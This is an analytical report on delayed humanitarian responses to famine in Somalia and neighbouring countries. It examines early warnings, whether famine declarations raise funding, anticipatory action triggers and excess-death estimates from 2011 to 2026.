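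The agencies' joint appeal for Somalia also stayed at about $530 million during the first half of 2011. One of Bailey's interviewees said that asking for more when donors had funded only 35 percent of the existing appeal "would have looked ridiculous". The timing discouraged a change too, because agencies had just finished their annual appeal when the warnings grew more urgent, and reopening it would have meant renegotiating their plans.

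Hillier and Dempsey (2012), in *A Dangerous Delay*, a briefing for Oxfam and Save the Children, add that recent Somali appeals reflected what agencies thought they could deliver rather than what people needed. This was a sensible way to plan projects, but it made the appeals a misleading measure of need. Because donors were giving so little, agencies did not ask for more, and donors who saw that the appeal had not grown could conclude that the situation had not changed much.

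Until the famine was declared, the agencies also argued over whether to send food or cash. WFP continued to favour food after it had left the south. Its country offices received a margin on the value of the food they delivered, so cash programmes would have brought them less income, and Bailey treats this loss as a plausible motive for WFP's position. WFP may also have believed that food was the better choice, although later evaluations found that the cash programmes worked.

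### How clear the warnings were

Chris Hillbruner of FEWS NET and Grainne Moloney of FSNAU, the two organisations that had issued most of the warnings, examined why so little followed. According to Seal and Bailey's summary of their findings, donors struggled to act on probabilities, and the warnings contained no definite statements about how many people would die. Too few people campaigned to draw attention to the crisis, and the politics of the war complicated decisions.

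Some of Bailey's interviews support the point about deaths. An early-warning provider told him that "all donors were interested in was total mortality". In February, FEWS NET warned that poor rains from April to June could lead to a severe crisis, but a donor said this warning was "not useful to unlock resources". Bailey recommends forecasting malnutrition and deaths, though he accepts that this is difficult. In Somalia, any such forecast would have depended on guesses about rain, epidemics, fighting and aid.

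The warnings were also hard to distinguish from those of other years. One aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". Malnutrition in the south was already above the usual emergency threshold of 15 percent in August 2010, after a good rainy season, so donors could not tell from a rate above 15 percent that 2011 would be much worse. They needed to look at the change from the usual level.

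The warning services also disagreed to some extent. Bailey's 2013 study reports that a few were less alarmed than FEWS NET and FSNAU, which may have added to the doubts of at least one major donor. Bailey thinks it more likely that officials used the differences as an "escape hatch", an excuse for not acting yet. The IASC, however, says that the agency heads responsible for Somalia misread the crisis. Bailey found that many agency staff did not know how bad conditions had become, because their organisations had so few people in the south. Managers had the bulletins, but many had little evidence of their own to check them against. Lack of knowledge therefore probably explains some of the inaction, along with any choice to wait.

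Donors responded quickly to a food crisis in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, even though the warnings were less severe than those for Somalia had been. The president of Niger appealed for help in October 2011 after a poor harvest, and one aid worker described the donors' backing as "almost a blank cheque". FEWS NET did not expect conditions to go beyond Phase 3, and agencies disagreed privately about how bad the crisis would become.

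Donors could therefore act early on an uncertain and disputed forecast. Niger's government had asked for help, and no group like al-Shabaab controlled the aid there. Donors and agencies also wanted to show that they had learned from the ongoing Somali famine. Even so, a large funding gap opened as needs grew. Parts of the Horn of Africa were still in Phase 4 when attention moved to the Sahel, so the severity of the warnings does not fully explain where the early money went.

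Hillbruner and Moloney's main conclusion, in the abstract published by FEWS NET, is that preventable food emergencies will probably continue, however good the warnings are, if nobody has an incentive to act early. They had reason to defend the quality of their own organisations' work, but what happened in the Sahel supports their conclusion. Better forecasts would have left officials with fewer excuses, but might not have changed what those officials stood to lose.

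### Waiting for proof

Hillier and Dempsey argue that governments, UN agencies, donors and charities all wanted to be certain how large a food crisis would be before they mounted a large response. They suggest that decision-makers feared wasting money or harming their reputations, worried that aid would undermine people's own ways of coping, or had grown tired of frequent droughts. They base these explanations on the agencies' experience and did not measure how much each one mattered.

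They also criticise their own employers, Oxfam and Save the Children. Both agencies had begun small responses by December 2010, but Oxfam made the crisis a corporate priority only at the end of June 2011 and Save the Children in early July. Some other agencies had done so as early as February. Oxfam and Save the Children had struggled to find money for southern Somalia, but declaring a priority was an internal decision that they could have made sooner.

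A news release about the briefing, carried in Scoop's *Failure To Respond To Early Signs Of Famine Cost Lives*, put the delay in large-scale aid at six months. For most of that time, agencies could say they were waiting to see whether the March to May rains would be good. That was a weak reason to wait in Somalia, where even average rains would not have ended the crisis, and it no longer applied in May, once the rains had clearly failed. Yet the large-scale response did not begin for roughly two more months. By June and July, donors did not need more proof that the drought would continue, so many were in effect waiting for proof of mass suffering, or for the news coverage that came with it.

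According to Hillier and Dempsey, the international relief system becomes fully operational only at Phase 4. In Somalia, this did not happen until Phase 5. They also note that malnutrition and deaths tend to accelerate as a crisis develops, so a donor who waits for a threshold has to respond when conditions are worsening fastest.

Waiting usually costs more as well. During Niger's food crisis in 2005, WFP's first deliveries in February cost $7 per person helped. By August, when the crisis was severe and donors were finally sending money, the cost had risen to $23. Other changes over those six months may have contributed to the rise, but it fits the general pattern that relief costs more when agencies have to organise it in a hurry.

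### The response in Kenya and Ethiopia

The same rains failed in Kenya and Ethiopia, where al-Shabaab did not govern and agencies could work with a national government. If access and US law fully explained the delay in Somalia, the response in those countries should have been prompt.

Duncalf, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2012), in *IASC Real-Time Evaluation of the Humanitarian Response to the Horn of Africa*, consulted more than 180 people in interviews, focus groups and workshops. They found that the government and aid agencies in Kenya took no decisive action until the March to May rains had failed, despite warnings since August 2010. A UN emergency fund approved some early projects but had paid out only about $6 million by mid-April 2011. The government declared a national disaster on 30 May. The UN-led team in Kenya formally applied for rapid emergency money on 14 July, six days before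 the famine declaration in Somalia. Duncalf and colleagues judged that pressure from news coverage, the "CNN effect", finally drove decision-makers to act.

According to Hillier and Dempsey, WFP also had trouble meeting its commitments in Kenya, even though nobody had banned it there. Insecurity near the Somali border hindered aid in Kenya's northeast, but it does not explain why the government and agencies were slow across the whole drought area.

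Ethiopia did better, and the IASC credits the warnings with prompting some early action there. The country already had the Productive Safety Net Programme, which gave regular cash or food to about 7.6 million people. In a bad year the programme could draw on a contingency fund of up to 20 percent of its budget, so officials did not have to set up a new relief operation. Even so, in February 2011 the government reported that only 2.8 million people needed emergency help, one of the lowest figures in recent years. It raised the figure to 4.5 million by July, and donors still suspected it was too low. A larger reserve for the safety net was not activated until September.

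The president of Puntland, a self-governing region in northern Somalia, announced a drought emergency in November 2010 and asked for international help. The regional government released emergency money, and businesses and Somalis abroad contributed. Malnutrition in parts of the region was far above the emergency threshold, but the crisis in the south largely overshadowed Puntland's, and the early announcement did not by itself secure a large international response.

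The Kenyan case shows that a response can be late even without al-Shabaab's bans or US restrictions on aid. It does not show how much these obstacles added to the delay in Somalia, because the two responses may have been late for different reasons. A new constitution and allegations of corruption in major projects distracted Kenya's government, while donors were cutting aid to Somalia because of al-Shabaab.

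The three countries are also not independent tests, because many of the same donors, agencies and warning services worked in all of them. Comparing them therefore cannot isolate the effect of caution at donor headquarters. The uprisings in the Arab world and Japan's earthquake and tsunami also drew attention everywhere in early 2011, which may have made the delay worse. But Hillier and Dempsey list earlier slow responses to droughts in the Sahel in 2005 and 2010 and in Kenya in 2005–06 and 2008–09. These make a recurring cause, such as officials' incentives, more likely.

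Kenya, Ethiopia and Somalia differed more in what happened to people than in when large-scale aid began. The IASC judged that relief reached most people in time in Kenya and Ethiopia. An evaluation cited by Hillier and Dempsey found that deaths there did not reach catastrophic levels, except among refugees. People in southern Somalia had to survive the delay during a war, without WFP food or a government safety net. Officials' incentives help explain why donors were late across the region. The delay killed so many more people in Somalia partly because of the war and restrictions on aid.

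### What an earlier declaration could have changed

Under the famine thresholds, the UN could not have declared famine much earlier than it did. Suppose again that the death rate among riverside farmers in Lower Shabelle rose steadily from 0.7 to 11.5 over the 90 days before the July survey. A survey covering the previous 90 days would first have found the threshold rate of 2 about 44 days into that rise, six and a half weeks before the actual survey. With perfectly timed surveys, the declaration might have come in early June instead of on 20 July. It could have come sooner if deaths had begun rising earlier, but probably not in time to replace the warnings of January or March.

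Six weeks would still have mattered, because about 1,000 more people than normal were dying each day at the peak. A declaration in June would have given donors the proof of harm that many were waiting for and made inaction more embarrassing. It would also have given agencies a clear reason to reopen their appeal. The US might have relaxed its restrictions and the argument over cash and food might have ended sooner, since both happened after the real declaration. But news coverage was also growing in June and July and may have prompted some of the response. Without that coverage, an earlier declaration might have had less effect.

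An earlier declaration could not have lifted al-Shabaab's ban on WFP. The group banned 16 more organisations four months after the actual declaration, when the famine was widely known. An earlier declaration also could not have made up for poor preparation. Agencies working with herders in the Horn of Africa had needed three to five months to start some projects. They found that they could cut this to days or weeks by preparing in advance, and most of that preparation needed no new funding. But agencies had made no joint contingency plan for southern Somalia, and no overall strategy emerged even after the famine was declared.

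Declaring famine earlier would also have left officials' incentives largely unchanged. If a declaration makes it safe to spend money, cautious officials will wait for it, whether it comes in June or July. But donors can act without one. Refugees International reports that during the 2017–18 drought they expanded aid before any formal declaration and relied on their field offices' judgement at important moments. Al-Shabaab was still fighting in Somalia at the time, so its presence did not rule out an early response. However, Oxfam and Save the Children's *Dangerous Delay 2* found that the response was again too late and too small when drought returned a few years later.

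## Checking whether declarations and warnings raise funding

After 2011, many aid workers and journalists came to believe that donors give large sums only after an official famine declaration. When Somalia neared famine again in late 2022, aid agencies called for a declaration. Oxfam's country director there said it would "certainly bring in more support", and the UN's famine coordinator later argued that action follows only after officials use the word "famine". Daniel Maxwell, Matthew Day and Peter Hailey collected these statements in *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* (Feinstein International Center, 2023) and checked the claim against funding records.

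Somalia's funding in 2022 does not fit well with the claim that famine declarations raise funding. Donors covered 93 percent of that year's appeal, although nobody declared a famine, and only 43 percent of the next one, according to OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2024 Monthly Updates* (2024).

### The Somali surge of 2011

The belief that declarations raise funding is based on what happened in Somalia in 2011. Bailey reports that donors had given $309 million to the joint appeal for Somalia by 20 July, the day of the declaration, and $625 million by 20 August. They gave $316 million in that month, more than in the previous seven months combined.

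Maxwell, Day and Hailey used the same OCHA database and found a much steeper rise, from $93.5 million to $1,028 million, or about elevenfold. The results differ mainly because Bailey's figures are running totals, while they compared two separate four-month periods. Their "before" period, March to June 2011, leaves out money that arrived earlier in the year. Their "after" period, July to October, includes the 19 days of July before the declaration. Monthly funding rose sharply on both measures, from about $44 million to $316 million in Bailey's figures and from $23 million to $257 million in theirs.

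The declaration's share of the jump is harder to estimate. US counter-terrorism rules had been holding back aid, and at about the time of the declaration, after months of negotiation, the US government issued a licence that eased them. The three researchers call the timing "somewhat coincidental", whereas the IASC evaluation had described donors relaxing their rules once the UN declared famine. If the licence was coming anyway, part of the jump would have happened without a declaration.

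### Sixteen findings compared

Maxwell, Day and Hailey repeated the four-month comparison for 16 findings between 2011 and 2022. The table gives funding after each finding divided by funding before it, so 1 means no change.

| Type of finding | Ratio for each case | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Famine, including "Famine Likely" | South Sudan 2020: 0.79; South Sudan 2017: 1.45; Nigeria 2016: 1.45; Somalia 2011: 11.0 | 1.45 |
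| Famine projection | Somalia August 2022: 0.39; South Sudan December 2017: 0.99; Somalia January 2017: 2.82 | 0.99 |
| Risk of Famine | Madagascar 2021: 0.67; Ethiopia 2021: 0.80; South Sudan May 2017: 0.93; South Sudan February 2016: 2.05; Somalia April 2022: 3.02 | 0.93 |
| Population in Phase 5 | Ethiopia 2017: 0.61; South Sudan May 2016: 0.68; Yemen 2017: 0.71; Yemen 2022: 2.77 | 0.70 |

Funding rose after seven of the findings and fell after nine. The median ratio for all 16 is 0.96, and no other ratio is close to Somalia's in 2011. Funding rose by 45 percent after South Sudan's 2017 declaration, but the country received about $1.2 billion in each of 2016, 2017 and 2018, so the annual totals don't show the increase. Funding fell by 21 percent after the "Famine Likely" finding there in 2020. In Nigeria, analysts identified a famine four months after it happened, when donors had already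 allocated most of their money for 2017.

According to a summary on the Feinstein International Center's website, Somalia's was the only declaration in more than a decade to have led to more funding. That is too strong, given the 45 percent rise in South Sudan. The three researchers' own wording, that there is little evidence of significant increases elsewhere, fits the numbers better.

They also suggest that warnings have a bigger effect than declarations. The median is higher for the four declarations (1.45) than for the eight projections and Risk of Famine statements (0.96), but funding at least doubled after three of those eight warnings and after only one declaration, Somalia's. With so few cases, the ranking depends on the summary statistic chosen.

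### The effect of the calendar

The comparison has a problem that the researchers do not discuss. Aid money arrives unevenly through the year. OCHA notes that reported funding typically rises a good deal between March and April, as donors pay out new budgets and agencies file their reports. A finding in February therefore has April in its "after" period, and a finding in July has April in its "before" period. Sorting the 16 cases this way gives a striking pattern:

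| Month of the finding | Position of April | Cases in which funding rose | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | In the "after" period | 5 of 5 | 2.77 |
| May to August | In the "before" period | 1 of 6 | 0.74 |
| November or December | In neither | 1 of 5 | 0.79 |

All three of the big rises after warnings are in the first row, so some of what looks like a response to a warning may just be the new budget year. The new budget year probably doesn't explain a tripling, though, because across all UN appeals, donors and agencies reported $2.1 billion in April 2023, only a little above the average of $1.8 billion a month for January to March. Somalia in 2011 is the only rise in the second row. It happened against the season, which makes it more convincing evidence of a response.

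Annual totals avoid this problem. The Food Security Information Network (2023) reports that Somalia's famine warnings brought in $1.1 billion in 2017 and $980 million in 2022, about twice the amount in 2016 and in each year from 2018 to 2021. These totals must cover only part of the aid, since in the 16-case comparison, $1.1 billion arrived in four months of 2022 alone. Even so, they suggest that donors gave Somalia more in the years of warnings. But donors may have been responding to the droughts themselves, which they could see without the IPC.

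### Other weaknesses in the comparison

The 16 cases are not independent, because ten come from Somalia or South Sudan and several periods overlap. The $1,107 million that Somalia received from April to July 2022 counts as "after" for the Risk of Famine statement in April and as "before" for the projection in August. The same money therefore produces both the largest rise after any warning and the largest fall in the whole table.

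Most of that money came from a single supplement by USAID, which based its decision on internal messages from FEWS NET going back to late 2021. The public finding in April may have had little influence on that decision. When donors learn of a crisis privately and pay early, their money can even be counted in the period before the finding, making it look as if the finding did not raise funding.

Donors also settle most of their humanitarian budgets long before the money reaches a country, though most keep some in reserve. A mid-year finding can therefore influence only a limited share of that year's spending. If funding falls after a finding, the finding may still have had an effect, because funding might have fallen further without it.

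The biggest gap is that national totals cannot show money moving within a country. In South Sudan in 2017, and to some extent in Pibor in 2020, agencies shifted resources towards the areas in famine. That shift would have mattered a great deal to hungry families in Unity State, but it has no effect on South Sudan's total.

### Money moving within Afghanistan

*Hearing the Alarm* (Kim 2026) examines aid at the province level, covering Afghanistan's 34 provinces from 2017 to 2022. Nineteen of them moved from Phase 3 to Phase 4 at least once. Kim compared the change in aid to each of these provinces after its first move with the change in provinces that never reached Phase 4 or had not yet reached it. Because all provinces go through the same budget year, this comparison accounts well for changes in aid that follow the budget calendar.

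An Emergency classification raised aid by roughly $0.8 million to $1.1 million per province over three months. The effect peaked in the second month and then faded. Sudden increases in conflict deaths, food prices or drought produced no comparable response, which suggests that donors were reacting to the classification itself.

On average, another 107,000 people per province entered Phase 4, so the extra aid came to between $7.64 and $10.32 for each of them over the three months. At Kim's estimated food cost of $2.94 per person per day, that would feed someone for three or four days.

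Only 22 percent of the aid records named a province, and Kim had to leave out the rest. About 71 percent of the money was reallocated from existing budgets, and money moved from one province to another would count as an increase even if Afghanistan received nothing extra. The estimated effect was about ten times as large for provinces that reached Phase 4 after the Taliban offensive began in May 2021 as for those that reached it earlier, although neither estimate is statistically significant. Kim's study is still the best evidence that a classification can direct money, but it concerns Phase 4, the phase below Famine.

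### Sudan in 2024 and Gaza in 2025

Sudan is a more recent test of whether a Famine finding raises funding. At the end of May 2024, two months before the finding in Zamzam camp, OCHA reported that donors had covered 15.7 percent of Sudan's $2.7 billion plan. The average for all UN appeals was 16 percent, according to OCHA's *May update* (2024). By the end of October, donors had covered 57 percent of Sudan's plan (OCHA, 2024), while the average was 37.3 percent (OCHA's *October update*, 2024). Sudan's plan was then about 20 points above the average, which looks like a strong response.

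The months in between tell a different story. The National (2024) gives $872 million, or 32 percent, for early August, just after the finding, and OCHA's *Country Focus* (2024) gives 41.1 percent for the end of that month. The pace was therefore:

| Period | Share of Sudan's plan covered | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| June and July | 15.7 to 32 percent | 8 points |
| August | 32 to 41.1 percent | 9 points |
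| September and October | 41.1 to 57 percent | 8 points |
| November and December | 57 to 65.2 percent | 4 points |

Money came in no faster after the finding than before it. Donors had pledged $2.1 billion for Sudan and its neighbours at a conference on 15 April, and aid agencies had launched a famine prevention plan that month in response to an early warning. The steady rise looks more like donors paying out those pledges than reacting to the finding, though the finding may have kept funding from slowing. OCHA reported that Sudan's appeal was 65.2 percent funded at the end of the year, compared with 45.5 percent for all UN appeals.

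More money alone could not have solved Sudan's problem. In August 2024 OCHA's head in Sudan told UN News (*Sudan famine*) that some donors were withholding funds until aid workers had access, while agencies needed six to eight weeks to turn money into operations. An agency that gets access before money can therefore miss the chance to deliver aid. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that a UN convoy reached Zamzam almost five months after the announcement. CSIS, a Washington think tank, had written in *Conflict, Hunger, and Famine in Sudan* (2024) that the tangible benefits of a formal declaration were unclear.

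Gaza is a poor test because so much else changed around the finding of 22 August 2025. UN News' *Gaza Strip* (2025) reported that donors had provided about 21 percent of a $4 billion appeal by 30 July. Global humanitarian funding fell from $37 billion in 2024 to $21 billion in 2025, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Global Collapse in Funding for the Food Insecure*. Supplies also depended on what Israel let in. The UN (2025) reported that almost as many goods entered Gaza in August as in the previous five months combined, but most of August had passed before the committee published its finding.

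### Whether to lower the bar

If declarations released money, declaring sooner would save lives. Arif Husain, WFP's chief economist, told Devex in 2023 that the IPC needed a method that works within hours. The IPC designed its procedure around drought, which leaves time for large surveys, but analysts in a war zone may get only a few hours in an area. A test that fast could keep the same threshold, but it would have to rely on weaker evidence.

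Luca Russo of FAO, who chaired the IPC's steering committee, feared that after a false declaration "people will not listen next time". Vanessa Roy of FEWS NET pointed out that the word "famine" also draws resources away from other places. Emily Farr, an Oxfam adviser, thought the classification was not too late and that donors should act earlier. Her emphasis differed from that of her colleague in Somalia.

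Maxwell, Day and Hailey side with the objectors. They argue that a lower threshold would turn every emergency into a "famine-prevention emergency" and make it harder to prioritize the worst crises. Maxwell and Hailey were defending a standard they had helped to apply as members of the Famine Review Committee. But they had been more critical of it around 2018, in ENN's *Evidence, Analysis, and the Politics of Declaring Famine*. They wrote that "famine declarations matter" and that the rules are good at preventing false declarations but bad at preventing missed famines, which may be the worse error.

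The funding record gives little support to the argument that a lower threshold for declaring famine would raise more money. The surge in funding for Somalia has not recurred, and it may have depended partly on how rare declarations were. Where budgets are fixed, an earlier declaration would mostly move money from one hungry population to another. That could still be worth doing if the population receiving it is in greater danger, and agencies did this in South Sudan. Missed famines remain a concern regardless of the funding evidence. Addressing that concern calls for better ways of judging incomplete data, which the IPC could adopt without changing the thresholds.

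Donors now face a large appeal based on warnings. ABC News' *UN chief warns of famine risk in Horn of Africa* (2026) reported that on 2 December 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to close a $2.8 billion gap for Sudan, South Sudan and Somalia. He cited the response to the warnings of 2017 as proof that early money saves lives. *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) quoted an FAO official as saying that aid to the five countries in gravest danger, including these three, fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2025. Aid would have to triple to return to its 2022 level. Only two of the eight projections and Risk of Famine statements in the 16-case comparison, those for Somalia in January 2017 and April 2022, came before a rise of about that size.

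## Acting on forecasts before the threshold is reached

When an appeal goes out, each donor has to judge whether the warning is serious enough to act on, and officials often have reasons to delay that judgement. In anticipatory action, agencies and donors agree on a trigger, a plan and a sum of money before a crisis begins, and aid is released when a forecast meets the trigger. Payment is then the default, so an official who wants to wait has to explain why.

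### How a pre-agreed trigger works

OCHA's first plan of this kind covers drought in Somalia. Its main parts, as described in the *Anticipatory Action Plan for Drought in Somalia* (2020) and OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Somalia* (2021), are these:

| Part | What the Somali plan lays down |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of the population that FSNAU and FEWS NET project will be in each phase |
| Level | More than 20 percent in Phase 3 or worse, and either a further rise of 5 percent or more than 2.5 percent in Phase 4 or worse |
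| Lead time | Projections every quarter, and activities lasting two to nine months |
| Fixed plan | A list of activities, such as repairing wells, treating livestock and giving cash |
| Committed money | The Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), a standing UN fund |
| Override | The UN's humanitarian coordinator in Somalia confirms the trigger, and the UN's emergency relief coordinator sets the sum |

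The planners used food insecurity as a stand-in for malnutrition and displacement, which tend to rise later. They also combined a level with a rate of change, which helps identify worsening years in a country where many people are always short of food.

The trigger's wording is ambiguous in two places, however. If 20 percent of people are in Phase 3 or worse, a "further 5%" could mean a rise to 21 percent or to 25 percent. The 2020 text also joins its three conditions with "and" and "or" in a way that could mean 2.5 percent of people in Phase 4 is enough on its own to release the money. OCHA's 2021 version removes the second ambiguity by adding "either".

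Lead time determines which activities are possible. According to the plan, cholera breaks out two to three weeks after water sources dry up, and measles after three to four months. A new borehole has to be ready before then, so agencies must start drilling on an early, less certain forecast, but they can wait for a better one before distributing cash. OCHA includes only activities that agencies can carry out between the trigger and when the help is most useful.

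Once a forecast reaches the trigger, the coordinator holds a one-day meeting to check whether local data contradict the forecast and whether drought is the main cause. Officials then estimate the likely impact, adjust the plan, apply for the money and wait for approval. The steps take 13 or 14 days in total. Officials can still stop or change the response, but they have a short list of questions to answer and a deadline for each step.

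### The UN scheme in 2020 and 2021

The forecast came close to the trigger in 2019 and reached it in 2020, when FSNAU projected that 22 percent of Somalis would be in Phase 3 or worse between July and September. CERF released $15 million that June. But *Learning from the Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia* (Gettliffe 2021) reports that a combination of locusts, floods and Covid-19, not drought, caused the projected food crisis. The plan warned that many of its activities would be of little use in such a crisis.

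OCHA went ahead partly because it regarded action as the default and wanted to learn from a first attempt. That was defensible, since people needed help whatever the cause, but the agencies had to rethink the activities, places and timing for three different threats, and so lost much of the benefit of planning in advance. Gettliffe found it unclear how far the work had prevented harm, and thought the agencies lacked capacity more than money. The agencies worked from July to December, so half of that time fell after the period the forecast covered.

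The consultancy Axiom later surveyed recipients of four of the projects for its *Beneficiary Assessment for Independent Evaluation of Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia* (2021). About 70 percent said the help had improved their lives, but they rated their willingness to recommend it at only about 5 out of 10. Depending on the project, 30 to 55 percent said the help had come early. Recipients in the livestock project said they had known 15 weeks ahead that their household would run short of food, and those in the nutrition project said they had known 5 weeks ahead. Axiom recommended tying each plan to a specific kind of shock and also using communities' own warnings.

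The second release, in 2021, was for a drought. After poor rains in late 2020, analysts projected that 21.5 percent of Somalis would be in Phase 3 or worse between April and June, and 3.2 percent in Phase 4 or worse. CERF gave $20 million to seven UN agencies, which reached 661,166 people at a cost of about $30 per person. Their work included building 28 boreholes.

The forecast reached the trigger in February, but CERF says the money arrived in April. The process therefore took at least five weeks, not two, and the money came at the start of the period the forecast covered. It still came before the worst of the drought. 60 Decibels (2022), a research firm, interviewed 1,444 recipients by telephone, and most of those who could recall a date said help reached them between May and October. They commonly described the end of 2021 as the hardest time.

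Kaur and Olmack report in *Listening to those in crisis* that nine in ten recipients were very satisfied with the timing of the aid, but only a quarter said it had met all or most of their needs. Recipients seem to have been happier than in 2020, which fits the view that a drought plan works best in a drought. But the two firms surveyed different projects and neither had a comparison group, so the surveys can't show what would have happened if the aid had come later or not at all.

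### The Red Crescent protocol and the loss of its data

The Somali Red Crescent's drought protocol, approved in 2024, avoids the problem of 2020 by requiring two signals at once. One is a forecast of the Standardised Precipitation Index (SPI-12), which compares twelve months of rainfall with the local long-term record. The other is an index based on FEWS NET's projections, weighted by population. The protocol therefore does not release money for a dry year in which people can still eat, or for hunger unrelated to drought.

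The disadvantage is that the trigger needs two working sources of data. In January 2025 the protocol reached its trigger just as the freeze on US aid took FEWS NET offline, according to Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action*. The Red Crescent and its partners had to consider whether the IPC's projections could replace FEWS NET's.

Researchers at the Heidelberg Institute for Geoinformation Technology, which had helped to develop the protocol, then compared the two sources for 2017 to 2025. The results come from Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, in *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*:

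| Measure | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Average phase in assessments of current conditions | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| Average phase in projections | 2.43 | 2.30 |
| Projections that matched the later assessment | 61.8 percent | 64.5 percent |
| Projections that were too severe | 26.6 percent | 22.0 percent |
| Projections that were not severe enough | 11.6 percent | 13.6 percent |

FEWS NET and the IPC agree on current conditions, but their projections differ. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET projected Phase 4 or worse in 20 to 30 percent of months and the IPC in no more than 10 percent. An agency that switched from FEWS NET to the IPC and kept the same threshold would release money far less often, and might not notice until it had missed a drought.

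FEWS NET and IPC projections were not very accurate at the levels that matter most for triggers. When either source projected Phase 4, the later assessment was a lower phase more often than it was Phase 4. Acting on such projections can still be justified, because on the cost estimates that Bailey cites for Wajir and southern Ethiopia, early action would pay for itself in both places if projections were right four times in ten.

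Seyffer and colleagues compare projections with later assessments by the same organisation, so their results measure consistency more than accuracy. They had 24 pairs of dates for FEWS NET and only 12 for the IPC, and FEWS NET was generally projecting further ahead. The researchers doubt that aid made many projections look too severe, because there was little anticipatory action in Somalia in those years. But ordinary aid was very large in 2017 and 2022, and the biggest overestimates came late in those droughts or after them, so some may reflect crises that aid had eased.

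An agency that depends on one source can choose a substitute in advance and set the new threshold so that it would have released money about as often in past years as the old one. The IPC is a weak substitute for FEWS NET in one respect, because cuts to data collection can damage both. Food prices or clinic admissions would provide more independent evidence. The agency also needs a rule for missing data. If a trigger requires two signals, losing one blocks the money by default, and data often disappear when war or aid cuts are making hunger worse. It would be safer to have a named official decide by a deadline when a signal is missing. The UN scheme is also vulnerable to missing data, since it relies on projections that FSNAU and FEWS NET produce together.

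### Somalia in 2017 and 2022

Donors also acted on projections for Somalia in 2017 and 2022, on a much larger scale and without automatic triggers. In September 2022 the Famine Review Committee concluded that Famine was likely around Baidoa and Burhakaba, in the southern region of Bay, between October and December if aid stopped in November, as funding at the time implied it would. *Famine projected in Somalia* (Button, 2022) reports that four rainy seasons had already failed, compared with two before the 2011 famine. Donors kept funding aid, and analysts classified no area in Famine in either drought.

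Many people died all the same. Yamna Ouchtar and colleagues estimate the toll of both droughts in *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024*, published in October 2026. They used 496 household surveys to fit a model that predicts the death rate in each district and month from a drought index, admissions for malnutrition, and suspected cases of measles and malaria. They then calculated excess deaths much as Checchi and Robinson had for the 2011 famine, but took the death rates of a calmer period as the baseline. They had two such periods to choose from, one in 2015–16 and one in 2020–21:

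| Drought | Baseline period | Excess deaths | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 to June 2019 | 2015–16 | 79,600 | 8,200–129,600 |
| January 2022 to June 2024 | 2015–16 | 71,100 | 28,200–125,100 |
| January 2022 to June 2024 | 2020–21 | 104,700 | 17,000–170,300 |

The intervals are wide because each estimate of excess deaths is a small difference between two large numbers. For 2022 to 2024, the model gives a total of 612,600 deaths, of which about 541,500 would have happened anyway. If the total were 5 percent lower, the excess would fall by 43 percent.

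The ages of the dead are even less certain. Children under five account for 64,500 of the 71,100 excess deaths, or 91 percent. The share is this high partly because the estimates for the first half of 2024 include 10,100 excess deaths among young children but 3,600 fewer deaths than normal in the whole population. Without those six months, the share is 73 percent. Ouchtar and colleagues modelled children separately and warn that doing so may exaggerate children's share of the deaths.

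An earlier study by some of the same researchers shows how much the estimated death toll depends on the model. *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* (Warsame, Frison and Checchi, 2023) estimated 44,700 excess deaths in 2017 and 2018, only 21 percent of them among children under five. Under other assumptions about what would have happened without a crisis, the estimate ranged from 19,400 to 163,800. The study had 91 usable surveys and covered six months less of the aftermath than the later one, but six months is too short to explain why the later estimate for children is five times as high.

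The crisis of 2010 to 2012 was far deadlier than that of 2022 to 2024, especially in proportion to population. It killed about 4.6 percent of the people in southern and central Somalia, the worst-hit part of the country, while excess deaths in 2022 to 2024 were about 0.4 percent of Somalia's whole population. These figures alone are not enough to credit early aid with the difference.

The estimates cannot show how many lives early aid saved, because they compare the drought with a time of no drought. Researchers would need to know how many people would have died in the same drought if aid had come late. Nobody observed that, and the model contains no data on who received food or cash. The estimate of 71,100 excess deaths would be the same whether early aid saved hundreds of thousands of lives in 2022 or far fewer.

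Comparing 2011 with the later droughts doesn't isolate the effect of earlier aid either, because other conditions had also changed. Agencies had better access in 2022, according to Button. In 2017 a day's wage still bought more than 20,000 kilocalories of cereal in most regions, whereas in 2011 the amount had fallen below 10,000. Aid may have helped keep food affordable in 2017, but prices and wages might have kept it affordable without aid.

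For the same reason, the deaths do not show that early action failed. Ouchtar and colleagues argue that better data and faster responses have not been enough, since the second drought killed about as many people as the first. But the population had grown by nearly 3 million and the rains had failed for several seasons in a row, so a similar death toll could just as well be a sign of progress.

The absence of a Famine classification is also a poor measure of success. Among people who had recently fled to camps in Mogadishu in 2022 and 2023, the crude death rate was 2.3 and the under-five death rate was 5.2, both above the famine thresholds. Warsame and colleagues found that excess deaths build up even at moderate levels of stress, such as Phase 3, and concluded that aid must reach full scale very early.

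### Baidoa in 2026

In September 2026 the IPC projected that nearly 26,000 displaced people in Baidoa would probably be in Catastrophe between October and December. It also reported a Risk of Famine among Baidoa's displaced people if El Niño brought more severe flooding and drove more people from their homes. In November the IPC withdrew the Risk of Famine because the severe flooding had not happened. Based on new data on food, malnutrition, deaths and displacement, it still classified the area in Phase 4 and expected it to stay there through December.

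The IPC's main forecast was an Emergency, which proved correct. It did not forecast a famine, so this was not a false alarm. With the Risk of Famine statement, it warned only that severe floods could lead to Famine. There were no severe floods, so it is not known whether they would have done so.

Conditional warnings can still be checked, but only over many cases. If analysts gave each of ten worst cases a 20 percent chance, they should expect about eight not to happen. If none of the ten happened, that would be only weak evidence that the analysts had exaggerated, because it would occur by chance about one time in nine. Fifty such warnings without a single worst case would be strong evidence. The IPC does not attach a probability to a Risk of Famine, which makes even this check difficult.

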